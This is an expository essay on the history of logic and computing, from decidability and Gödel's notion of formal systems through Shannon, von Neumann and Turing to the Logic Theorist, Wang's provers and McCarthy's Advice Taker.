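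These logics differ in whether they allow relations. One-place predicates can't express "is the head of", nor can they express "is the next stage after" and "is on the square", which Turing needed to describe his machines. The horse inference is easy, and some restricted logics with relations still have decision procedures. Full first-order logic has none, because with enough relations and quantifiers it can describe any computation.

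This affects the claim that validity depends on form. In 1921 Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that one can recognise "in the symbol alone" that a logical truth is true. He was right about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which has a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the extension to quantifiers problematic, because no algorithm decides which sentences with quantifiers are valid. Even if the form of a formula settles whether it is valid, no single mechanical method can always determine this from the form. No algorithm can even calculate an upper limit on the length of a valid formula's shortest proof, because a machine could then decide validity by checking every proof up to that length.

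### How "formal" came to mean "mechanical"

In the early 1930s Gödel explained mechanical procedures in terms of form. Cassou-Noguès (2008) finds that before 1937 he called a procedure "mechanical" if its rules depended only on the outward shape of symbols, not on their meaning. After Turing's paper he could instead explain formal systems in terms of mechanical procedures. In a 1964 postscript, quoted in Svozil's *Physical Unknowables*, he wrote that one can simply define a formal system as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas", and he took "mechanical procedure" to mean what a Turing machine can do. In another late note he insisted that the term "formal system" should never be used for anything else.

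A mechanical procedure operates on symbols according to their form, and a formal system, in Gödel's sense, is a mechanical procedure for producing formulas. Read as a conceptual claim, the thesis that machine intelligence requires formal reasoning is therefore partly true by definition, because any rules a digital computer could follow count as formal. Even a program that prints horoscopes is a formal system in this sense, if its sentences count as formulas.

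The connection is partly a matter of definition, but it also depends on a claim that could have been false. Turing started from what a person with paper and pencil can see and remember, and argued that a machine with a finite table can do everything such a person does by rote. Sieg warns of a "subtle circularity" in the other direction. Gödel held that any function a formal system can compute belongs to a mathematically defined class, the general recursive functions. If that class is used to define which systems are formal, part of the result is built into the definition.

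Raguní objects to Gödel's use of "formal". If every true statement about the natural numbers is added to the axioms of arithmetic, the rules of inference still ignore meaning, so the system is formal in the older sense, but by Gödel's theorem no machine can list its axioms. The example shows that rules can ignore meaning without the whole system being mechanical. Raguní concedes that the choice of word is a convention, and for a programmer Gödel's convention is the useful one, since a system whose axioms nobody can list cannot be programmed.

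### Incompleteness as an objection to machine intelligence

Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. In the best-known version, from 1961, John Lucas argued that for any consistent machine that produces truths of arithmetic, a person can see that its sentence G is true, but the machine can never produce G. He concluded that the person is not that machine and, since this holds for every machine, that the mind is not a machine.

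Turing had already answered this kind of argument in 1950, in a paper that Sieg discusses. He noted that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the limitation. He also granted that a person might outdo a particular machine, but thought this a petty triumph, because other machines might be cleverer than that person and there was "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines".

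Lucas's argument is also weak because the theorem shows only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent. People may be confident that a simple theory of arithmetic is consistent, but nobody could tell this about a machine as complicated as a mathematician's brain by looking at its table. A machine can also derive this conditional statement, since that is how Gödel proved his second theorem. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, says that Lucas begs the question and that the reasoning even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

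Gödel believed that minds surpass machines, but in 1951 he claimed to have proved only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He rejected the second possibility because he shared Hilbert's confidence that people can find an answer to every precise mathematical question. To conclude that the mind is more than the brain, he also had to assume that the brain is a finite machine and that every finite machine is a Turing machine. Sieg considers all of these assumptions controversial.

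The theorems also do not prevent a machine from proving whatever people can prove from stated axioms. They apply to a fixed set of rules, and Turing did not expect an intelligent machine to keep to one. In a 1948 report that Sieg quotes, he wrote that a universal machine has discipline, but that this "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He thought intelligence also requires initiative, which Peirce had found missing in every machine. Turing wanted to discover what initiative consists of in people and copy it in machines. In 1954 he wrote that results like his own go some way towards showing, within mathematics, the inadequacy of "reason" without the support of common sense.

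## Whether the digital computer came out of logic

Turing described his universal machine in 1936, and by 1950 electronic computers that stored their programs in memory were running in Britain and the United States. On the historical reading of the argument, the study of logical form led from Turing's machine to these computers. The investor Chris Dixon popularized this view in his 2017 *Atlantic* essay *How Aristotle Created the Computer*. He thinks the history of computers makes more sense as a history of ideas, mainly from mathematical logic, than as a history of objects such as the abacus.

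Dixon's account of Turing relies on the logician Martin Davis. According to Davis, people before Turing thought of machine, program and data as entirely separate. The machine was a physical object, the program was a plan, perhaps punched into cards, and the data were the input numbers. But the table that Turing's universal machine reads from its tape is a machine from one point of view and data from another. Modern computers likewise keep programs and data in one memory, a design engineers call the *stored program*.

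Historians disagree about whether this design came from Turing, although Dixon says they generally agree that it did. The philosopher Jack Copeland credits Turing with it in *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013), but he admits that there is no real consensus. He quotes Moshe Vardi, the editor of a leading computing journal, who called the claim "simply ahistorical".

### Shannon's algebra of switches

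Dixon's other main example is Claude Shannon, who, according to University College Cork, had encountered Boolean algebra in a philosophy class at Michigan. As an engineering student at MIT, he applied it to relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Telephone exchanges depended on complicated relay circuits, and engineers had no systematic theory for designing them.

In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), Shannon gave a contact the value 0 when it is closed and lets current through, and 1 when it is open. Addition represents two contacts in series, and multiplication represents two in parallel. One open contact blocks a series path, so 1 + 0 = 1. A parallel path is blocked only when both contacts are open, so 1 × 0 = 0. X′ represents a contact that is open exactly when X is closed.

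If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", these are the rules for "or", "and" and "not". Only one of Shannon's starting rules, 1 + 1 = 1, differs from ordinary arithmetic. It holds because two open contacts in series block the current no more than one does. Jevons had made the same change to Boole's algebra.

One of Shannon's examples is a circuit with 13 contacts:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

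1. W is in series with everything else, so the rest of the circuit matters only when W is closed. One can therefore put W′ = 1 in the rest. Since S + 1 + Z = 1, this leaves W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V).
2. X and Y are now in series with the rest too, so they can be 0 inside the brackets. This leaves W + X + Y + Z(Z′ + S′V).
3. Multiplying out gives W + X + Y + ZZ′ + ZS′V. One of Z and Z′ is always closed, so ZZ′ = 0 and drops out.

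The result is W + X + Y + ZS′V, which has six contacts and behaves exactly like the original. Finding it did not require tracing the current through the wires.

Herman Goldstine, who worked on one of the first electronic computers, later wrote that Shannon's paper helped turn circuit design from an art into a science. *Switching the Engineer's Mind-Set to Boolean* (Bullynck, 2019) finds that this change was much slower. At first engineers could use the algebra in only a few situations, and they still needed other techniques and their own know-how. An earlier version, *The engineer's "peculiar sort of frustration" with Shannon's Boolean algebra*, puts the delay at about a decade. One difficulty was that a formula like the one above can describe only series and parallel connections. *Less is more in the Fifties* (De Mol, Bullynck and Daylight, 2018) quotes Shannon's later concession that the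 cheapest circuit was often of another kind. It also notes that researchers in Japan, Germany and Russia had similar ideas around the same time, so the method probably did not depend on Shannon having taken a particular philosophy class.

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed Shannon's techniques in the 1940s for telephone switching and relay calculators. Outside Bell Labs, Sugimoto (2010) found in *Making Computers Logical*, few people working on computing machinery cited Shannon's paper. This suggests that it had little influence on them, but doesn't prove it, because engineers can use a method without citing it. Sugimoto traces part of the paper's later fame to Edmund Berkeley, an insurance actuary who had hoped to apply Boolean algebra to the clauses of contracts. Berkeley promoted Shannon's work in his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*. He gave a whole chapter to a logic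 machine that two Harvard students had built in 1947, and reported that they had got the idea from Shannon's paper. It was the only machine in the book designed for logical reasoning rather than calculation.

### Neurons in the EDVAC report

A team at the University of Pennsylvania completed the electronic computer ENIAC in 1945. Its programmers had to rewire it for each new problem. The mathematician John von Neumann, once a leading member of Hilbert's circle, joined the team to plan its successor, EDVAC. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) divides a computer into parts for arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. Haigh (2014) writes in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* that historians agree this design inspired the whole first wave of modern computers. They disagree about how many of its ideas came from von Neumann rather than the engineers on the team.

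The report does draw on logic. Von Neumann drew its circuits with a notation from *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity* (1943), in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated nerve cells as logical devices and cited Turing. Their simplified neuron fires if enough excitatory signals reach it at once and no inhibitory signal does. A neuron with two inputs works as "or" if it needs one signal to fire, and as "and" if it needs both.

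A pair of such neurons can add two binary digits. The first needs two signals, so it fires only when both digits are 1, and this gives the carry. The second needs one signal, but an inhibitory line from the first neuron stops it when both digits are 1. It therefore fires for 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, and gives the sum digit. (The digits must reach the second neuron one step late, together with any signal from the first.)

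But von Neumann made his main decisions for engineering reasons. He chose binary numbers because the simplest arrangements of vacuum tubes have two states. He estimated that multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps. That would take a relay machine at least ten seconds, so designers of such machines duplicated equipment to do many steps at once. Vacuum tubes could do all the steps one after another in about a thousandth of a second, with much less equipment. He calls one of the machine's central functions "logical control", but he means carrying out operations in the right order, not drawing inferences.

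### Babbage and the human computers

Von Neumann's first example of a task for his machine is solving a partial differential equation numerically. Dunning puts computers in a tradition of numerical calculation separate from Jevons's work on logic. A "computer" was originally a clerical worker, often a woman, who did long calculations for a large scientific project. The name "electronic computer" distinguished the machine from the person.

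Charles Babbage, whose engines inspired Jevons, belongs to the same tradition. He wanted steam-powered machinery to take over the slow and costly work of calculation. His Difference Engine was to produce mathematical tables by addition alone. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences go up by 2 each time. So the machine can add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. In the 1830s Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, which had a "store" for numbers, a "mill" for arithmetic, and punched cards that determined its operations. He never completed either machine, but he had the idea of one machine that does different jobs when given different instructions before Boole published anything on logic and, as Haigh points out, a century before Turing.

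Turing's 1936 analysis owes something to this tradition too, since the "computer" in his paper is a person calculating by rule. *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* (Corry, 2017) describes how L. J. Comrie organised teams of human computers in Britain. Each member did one fixed task on the numbers she received and passed the result on. Corry thinks Turing's machines may describe such a team even better than one person. In that respect logicians learned from calculation, an influence that Dixon's one-way account leaves out.

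By 1945 several teams had built machines that read their instructions from paper tape. According to Haigh, Turing had not influenced these teams, and von Neumann knew their machines well.

Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, is harder to classify. Randell reports in *The COLOSSUS* that the first one was running in 1943, with 1,500 valves and electronic circuits for Boolean operations as well as for counting and binary arithmetic. So not every early electronic machine was built just for numerical work. Turing did not design Colossus, though people often assume he did because he did related work at the same secret site. The British government released photographs of it only in 1975, which limits how much designers elsewhere could have learned from it.

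### What von Neumann took from Turing

Von Neumann knew Turing at Princeton before the war, but there is little evidence that their acquaintance had anything to do with computers. In 1937 he recommended Turing for a fellowship and praised his work on two mathematical topics, neither of them computability. Corry adds that von Neumann had abandoned logic by then, and that only two people asked Turing for copies of his 1936 paper.

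By the second half of 1945 von Neumann understood the universal machine very well. In the typescript of three lectures from that time, which survives among Goldstine's papers, he calls the idea "simple and neat" and explains it in a few sentences. He gives about twice as much space to McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. He warns that the comparison with real computers fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Yet he does not mention Turing's machine in the First Draft or in his other detailed design papers of 1945 and 1946.

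Haigh and his colleague Mark Priestley conclude that von Neumann did not learn how to design a computer from the universal machine. Daylight objects to treating this as a yes-or-no question, since some of what von Neumann knew, such as his background in engineering, could not be put in writing. The objection is fair and makes von Neumann's silence weaker evidence than it first seems, but it is not evidence that he used Turing's idea.

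Haigh also compares Turing's paper with the First Draft. Turing's paper has no numbered memory locations, no instructions that consist of an operation followed by an address, and no machine that alters its own instructions. Von Neumann let programs change the addresses in their instructions, but not the operations. Haigh thinks the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly for the neuron notation.

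Haigh goes a little too far when he says that Turing's machine had no internal writable memory. The universal machine writes on the same tape that holds the other machine's table, so Davis is right that program and data share one medium. But a shared medium was only one of many ideas a designer needed, and it didn't help with the hardest practical problem, building a large, fast memory that worked. Haigh thinks that problem mainly determined whether computer projects of the late 1940s succeeded or failed. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, proposed storing data as pulses in tubes of mercury, and Freddy Williams at Manchester managed to store data on a cathode-ray tube.

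### Turing's own computer

Copeland believes that Turing wanted to build a universal machine from the start. Max Newman, who had taught Turing, wrote much the same in an obituary of him. Newman was in a position to know, but he was writing 18 years later, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges found "not a shred of direct evidence" from the time.

The machines Turing tried to build before the war were quite different. In 1937 he designed an electric multiplier out of relays, using the parallel between Boolean algebra and binary arithmetic. In 1939 he began a machine to calculate values of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. He based it on a tide-predicting machine in Liverpool that added the motions of pulley wheels, and he could not think of any use for his own machine unconnected with the zeta function. Corry takes this as a sign that Turing was not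 yet considering a general-purpose digital computer.

After the war Turing read von Neumann's report and then designed a computer called the ACE. He wrote in a note that the single tape in his 1936 paper would not do for a practical machine, because the time needed to reach an item on it grows with the amount stored. But in a lecture he called computers like the ACE "practical versions of the universal machine". De Mol and colleagues see a logician's habits in his design. Turing knew that a few simple operations are enough for any computation, so he kept the circuits simple and left more of the work to the programmer.

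Harry Huskey, who had worked on the ACE, used this approach in a small commercial computer, the Bendix G-15 of 1955. The manufacturer insisted on adding built-in multiplication and division, and made about 300 of the machines. The G-15 is good evidence that logic influenced hardware, though by then Turing's ideas had been combined with von Neumann's.

In *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy*, Daylight asks anyone who makes a general claim about Turing's influence to name several people for whom it holds. The same test is useful for claims about logic's influence. Shannon and Turing pass easily, since both studied logic and then applied it to machines. Von Neumann passes in part, because he took a notation from logic and had a logician's taste for simple designs. Babbage and the builders of the tape-controlled machines do not pass, and without them von Neumann would have had much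 less to simplify. So logic was one source of the digital computer, but the evidence does not show that it was a necessary one.

### How Turing became a founder

In the 1950s the logician Hao Wang, who had also worked in industry, wrote that Turing's theory had "not much influenced" the construction of digital computers. But by then a few programmers had started to use it. In *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?*, Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol name John Carr, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, all influential members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The three programmers wanted to connect programming with modern logic and learned about Turing's work partly from a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene. By the end of the decade, Carr and Gorn were using Turing's universal machine to explain why the same task can be done by circuits or a program.

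The historians also quote the ACM council's minutes. In 1965 a committee proposed an annual lecture in honour of "Allen" Turing, misspelling his name. The next year the chairman of the awards committee argued that an award would improve the association's image as a professional society, and suggested naming it after Turing or von Neumann. The first Turing Award went to Perlis. These documents explain how Turing became a symbol of the field, but they cannot establish how much von Neumann drew on his work in 1945. They also show that Turing's theory had become useful to people who wrote programs, even if the engineers who built the first computers had largely done without it.

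## The Logic Theorist, 1955 to 1960

In the autumn of 1955 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation in California, started work on the Logic Theorist (LT), a computer program that would find proofs in logic. Finding a proof, unlike checking one, was not yet a clerical task, and Peirce had asked how a machine could ever get through a proof of 70 or 80 steps.

Before LT, Martin Davis wrote a program in 1954 that proved theorems about addition, but he did not publish the results, so O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, treats LT as the first published theorem-proving program. LT is better known as the first AI program, but that claim is shakier. Popular Science reports that people disputed it at the time and still do, and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, points out that Arthur Samuel's checkers program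 was a couple of years older.

### Why *Principia*

LT's problems came from chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which covers propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The book suited a program well because it has five axioms for this logic and many of the chapter's sixty or so theorems depend on earlier ones. It also prints proofs to compare with the machine's. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, put the problems at about the level of high-school geometry.

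They also told readers that they could ignore what the symbols stood for and think of the task as rearranging them. The first axiom, "(p or p) implies p", holds for any sentence p, so if frogs are fish or frogs are fish, then frogs are fish.

Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted the Logic Theorist (LT) to derive formulas from Whitehead and Russell's axioms. Nobody needed a new program to find out whether the formulas were valid, because propositional logic has a decision procedure. But that procedure, trying every combination of true and false, does not produce a derivation. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) contrasted LT with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. LT relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success.

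### How LT looked for a proof

LT could use four rules of inference.

- Substitution: put any expression in place of a variable, as long as you do it everywhere the variable occurs.
- Replacement: exchange a connective for its definition. "A implies B" is defined as "not-A or B", so either can stand in for the other.
- Detachment: from "A" and "A implies B", write "B".
- Chaining: from "a implies b" and "b implies c", write "a implies c".

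Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a claim that implies its own falsehood is false. The Logic Theorist's proof takes three lines.

1. (p or p) implies p. (axiom)
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. (from line 1, with not-p in place of p)
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. (from line 2, because "not-p or not-p" is the definition of "p implies not-p")

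Anyone can check this in a few seconds. But one can substitute infinitely many expressions into the axiom, and there are four other axioms to try. The rules permit all of those substitutions and do not indicate which one works.

LT reduced its choices by working backward from the theorem it had to prove. Suppose the goal is "r implies (r or r)" and the program is trying the axiom "p implies (q or p)". To match the first letters, p must become r, and to match the rest, q must become r too. The program calculates this substitution from the goal instead of guessing it.

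If no substitution gave the goal, LT looked for an easier goal. In the detachment method, it searched for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the goal, and then tried to prove A. To prove "a implies c", it could chain forward from a known theorem "a implies b", which left "b implies c" to prove, or backward from a known theorem "b implies c", which left "a implies b". LT put each new goal on a list and applied the same methods to it, so one problem could grow into a large tree of subproblems.

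Newell and colleagues give the example of "p implies p". Substitution fails because LT finds no similar theorem to substitute into. Detachment finds "p implies (q or p)", which becomes "p implies (not-p or p)" and then, by the definition of "implies", "p implies (p implies p)". This has the right form, but LT would then have to prove "p" alone, which is hopeless because p could be any sentence. Forward chaining succeeds because LT already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)" and only needs "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

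Even with these methods, trying every stored theorem would have been slow. LT therefore calculated a short description of each expression from its number of levels, its number of different variables, and the number of places for variables on each side. "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" have the same description, since both have one variable, one place on the left and two on the right. LT tried substitution only in theorems whose description matched the goal's, about one in ten. This *similarity test* could miss a theorem that would have worked, but the designers accepted that risk because expressions that look alike are often only a step or two apart.

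### What it proved

People carried out the Logic Theorist's steps by hand before the program ran on a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Simon's memory of an evening in January 1956 when he gathered his wife, three children and some graduate students, and handed out index cards. Each person acted as one subroutine or one piece of the memory. Turing had argued that a person calculating by rote needs only a written note to know what to do next, and Simon's group worked in a similar way.

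According to Popular Science, LT was the only working program presented at that summer's Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Shrager says the same in his introduction, but his history of the program dates the first proofs by computer to late 1956 and early 1957. The history looks more reliable, since *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND paper of July 1956, describes a specification and leaves implementing it on a computer for later.

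LT ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC, a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. In the main experiment, the researchers stored the axioms and presented the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order. LT proved 38 of them, adding each to its stock for use in later proofs. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step.

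The report on these runs, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), attributes most of the 14 failures to limits on time or memory. LT could not have proved one theorem even with unlimited time and memory, and its designers suspected the same of another. Although *Principia*'s rules are sufficient to derive every theorem of propositional logic, LT's methods for applying them could not find a proof for every theorem.

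LT's success also depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", in about ten seconds. One proof substitutes not-p for p in "p or not-p" and applies the definition of "implies". With only the axioms, LT found no proof. When the researchers gave it the axioms and theorem 2.03 as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. But having more theorems could also slow it down. LT took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

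To show how much the heuristics helped, Newell and colleagues compared LT with a procedure that used none. This procedure starts from the axioms and generates every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on until the desired theorem appears. They nicknamed it the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce all the books in the museum. They estimated that it would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that LT proved in a few minutes.

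The comparison shows that selection made the difference, because both procedures use the same axioms and rules. It gives very little evidence of how LT would do against a good algorithm.

### Wang's programs

Hao Wang wrote a good algorithm at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1958. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports the results.

| | LT on JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on an IBM 704 |
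|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems of chapter 2 | 38 proved | All proved, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program also proved the rest of the propositional theorems in *Principia*'s first five chapters, about 220 in all, in 37 minutes. Reading the cards and printing the proofs took most of that time, and the calculation took less than three minutes. The gap between the two methods is very large, but the times exaggerate it because the IBM 704 was faster than JOHNNIAC and LT ran through an interpreter, which slowed it further.

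Wang got these results by changing the rules of proof. He borrowed a way of writing proofs that Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had developed in the 1930s, in which each line has formulas on both sides of an arrow. A line is valid if at least one formula on the right is true whenever every formula on the left is true. Theorem 2.45, for example, states that "not-(P or Q) implies not-P".

1. not-(P or Q) ⇒ not-P
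2. ⇒ not-P, P or Q (the formula on the left loses its "not" and changes sides)
3. P ⇒ P or Q (not-P loses its "not" and changes sides)
4. P ⇒ P, Q (on the right, "or" becomes a comma)

P is now on both sides, so line 4 is valid, and so is every line above it. If the formula isn't a theorem, the same procedure gives a counterexample. For example, "P or Q ⇒ P" splits into "P ⇒ P", which is valid, and "Q ⇒ P", which fails when Q is true and P is false.

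Wang's program always deals with the leftmost connective, so it has no decisions to make. Every step removes a connective, so the program always finishes. The Logic Theorist could not have worked this way because it used detachment. To prove B by detachment, one must find an A for which both "A" and "A implies B" are theorems, and nothing limits A's length or form. In Wang's system, every line of a proof consists of parts of the original formula.

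This is slow when formulas are long, because some rules turn one line into two. One of Wang's test formulas contains "if and only if" 13 times, and its complete proof has about 16,000 lines. The computer took almost half an hour to settle the formula without printing the proof, and Wang estimated that it would take five hours with printing.

Wang wrote another program for the next five chapters of *Principia*, which add quantifiers and the equals sign. It proved 139 of 158 theorems. Of the 19 it missed, 12 failed because of defects that Wang knew how to repair, and the other seven needed some simple rearrangement first. Wang was surprised that all 158 belonged to a part of first-order logic that has a decision procedure, although first-order logic as a whole has none. *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, a Harvard Crimson article on two lectures Wang gave in 1960, reports that a newer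 IBM machine proved 376 theorems in nine minutes. Wang had first spent seven hours putting them into code, the kind of work Venn had said people would always have to do for a logical engine.

Wang was scathing about LT. He wrote that there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, but that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken". He thought it hardly fair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He answered the objection that algorithms do not produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's sense by saying he could not see why his proof of 2.45 was any less acceptable than LT's. Wang's proof is certainly just as good a reason to believe the theorem, but it is not a derivation from *Principia*'s axioms, and it reveals little about how people search for such derivations.

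### Proving theorems or modelling people

Wang admitted that people would call his comparison unfair, since the two approaches were so different. Its fairness depends on the purpose of LT, which its designers described differently at different times. The 1956 paper presents LT as part of a research programme on complex information-processing systems, using methods like those people use. In 1958 Newell and colleagues wrote that they had built LT to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data about human beings, though they had firmly believed that only a program with many human processes would work. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* gives a simpler account, in which Newell aimed steadily, from the autumn of 1955, to understand the human mind through computer simulation.

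The 1958 statement seems the most trustworthy because it is a reluctant concession. It appeared in a psychology journal, in a paper that presented LT as a theory of how people solve problems.

Newell, Shaw and Simon's main evidence that LT solved problems as people do was that it worked. They granted that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, but argued that the only other fully specified methods were exhaustive searches that would take centuries. That argument was reasonable when the paper came out in 1958, but within months Wang's program showed that proving these theorems quickly did not require anything like human problem solving.

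Newell and colleagues also listed ways in which LT resembled people. It did better when the problems came in a helpful order, it benefited from hints, and it could get stuck on one approach. LT has an advantage here over Wang's program, which proves every theorem from scratch and so cannot benefit from order or hints. But such resemblances are easy to produce, since any program that reuses its earlier results will be sensitive to order. Wang noticed that his program for quantifiers would print 15 lines in quick succession and then pause for over two minutes, "as if it were thinking hard", when it was only trying substitutions one after another. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that a detailed test against human subjects would have to wait for new experiments.

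Simon was making large claims for the Logic Theorist while it still existed only on paper. Edward Feigenbaum remembered him walking into a class in January 1956 and announcing, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." Newell and colleagues claimed in 1958 that the program removed the mystery from problem solving by showing that a successful problem solver needs only simple processes organised in the right way. In another paper that year, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem, but neither had happened by 1968.

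Simon may have been proudest of LT's proof of theorem 2.85, which was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. He told Russell about it, and Russell was delighted. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the team wrote a short article that listed LT as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it. The proof was a small but real discovery, though a program could improve on *Principia* without heuristics. Whitehead and Russell had used laws about quantifiers to prove theorem 13.3, while Wang's program proved it by propositional logic alone, a result Wang at first thought was due to a bug.

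### What the rules leave open

Newell and colleagues' central point was that rules of inference are "permissive, not mandatory". The rules of chess likewise determine which moves are legal, but a player who knows only the rules will lose. Every rule that LT applied was content-independent and had been in print since 1910. The three men added a way to choose among legal steps, which *Principia* does not provide.

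Wang's program had nothing to choose, but its success shows only that a clever set of rules can make choice unnecessary for some parts of logic. The need to choose returns in full first-order logic. There, Wang's method replaces the variables with one set of terms after another until some combination of the results is valid. He observed that a person often finds the right combination without going through all the earlier ones, and said it was difficult to find sufficiently general strategies for doing this. He also thought that LT's strategies might be less wasteful in areas where no efficient algorithm was available.

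A good choice is also harder to recognise than a legal step. Shrager got LT running again from the code of a teaching version in Einar Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963). Once the program had stopped crashing, Shrager could not tell whether it was abandoning a line of search for a good reason or because of a bug. Shaw described the same difficulty with the early programs in an interview for Pamela McCorduck's history of AI. Shrager eventually had two language models, Gemini and Claude, read through thousands of lines of output, and the last fault turned out to be in a routine for copying lists. The program proved 16 of the 23 theorems it attempted, but this is not an exact check on the figure of 38, because Stefferud had added a new method of replacement.

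LT's way of choosing was nevertheless as mechanical as its rules of inference. The similarity test counts levels, variables and places, and gives the same result whether p stands for a sentence about frogs or one about triangles. So LT is good evidence that a machine can search for a proof, as well as check one, using only the form of expressions. The test is not a law of logic, and a formula that passes it may be useless, but Newell, Shaw and Simon kept it because it saved time.

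## Common sense in logic: from the Advice Taker to Cyc

The Logic Theorist's heuristics were built into its code, so changing how it searched meant reprogramming it. John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1958) proposed one called the Advice Taker. It would store facts as sentences in a logical language and apply one deduction routine to them, whatever they were about. Advice on how to solve problems would be written in the same language.

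McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. He preferred statements to commands because the order of statements matters much less, which makes it easy to add an afterthought, and because the person giving advice needs to know very little about the program. He also thought that a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it.

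### Getting to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The Advice Taker has to work out that he should walk to his car and drive. McCarthy wrote down 16 premises for this, which come to roughly the following in English:

- I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home.
- Home and the airport are in the county.
- If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
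- I can walk between any two places at home. If I am at the car, I can drive it from where it is to anywhere in the county.
- After going to a place, I am at that place.
- I want to be at the airport.
- If a series of actions leads to something I want, do the first action.

The argument then takes eight steps. The man can walk from the desk to the car, and walking there will put him at the car. From the car he can drive to the airport, and driving there will put him at the airport. So walking and then driving will get him from the desk to the airport, where he wants to be. The last line is a command, "walk to the car", which the program would carry out.

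McCarthy barred the deduction routine from using any heuristic that depends on the subject under discussion. He wrote that the Advice Taker's intelligence, if it had any, would be in the procedures that choose which premises to reason from, not in the routine itself, since applying the routine to everything the program knows would take too long. He imagined filing sentences under headings, so that the program would look first under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be somewhere, then under wanting in general. He had not settled the details and planned to formalise the heuristics in another paper before he started programming.

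In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He complained that "at" can't be transitive if it means "close to", because if it were, everything would be close to everything else. McCarthy replied that by "at" he meant only the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, which is transitive.

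Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to the car" follows from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might cancel his flight, and the right decision depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car. McCarthy answered that the logic was supposed to be faultless but that nobody could guarantee the premises. He was right about the logic. The conclusion follows because, under the last premise, the man should take the first step of any plan that leads to something he wants. But that premise is bad because it leaves out the plan's drawbacks and the alternatives. A true version would have to account for taxis, traffic and much else.

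Bar-Hillel's main objection was about relevance. A machine with millions of facts in memory would still have to find the few it needed. He did not think any program could sort all the facts in the universe by whether they were relevant to an arbitrary problem, and he considered this many orders of magnitude harder than finding proofs in propositional logic. McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he thought the airport example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once someone had solved them.

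### Robinson's resolution rule

The Advice Taker needed a deduction routine that could handle quantifiers. In programs like Wang's, the number of combinations of terms to try in place of the variables grew enormously. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) mentions an earlier program that relied on a mathematician to guess the right terms. Robinson wrote that one really wanted a "benevolent and omniscient demon" to supply them, and his resolution rule comes quite close to doing so.

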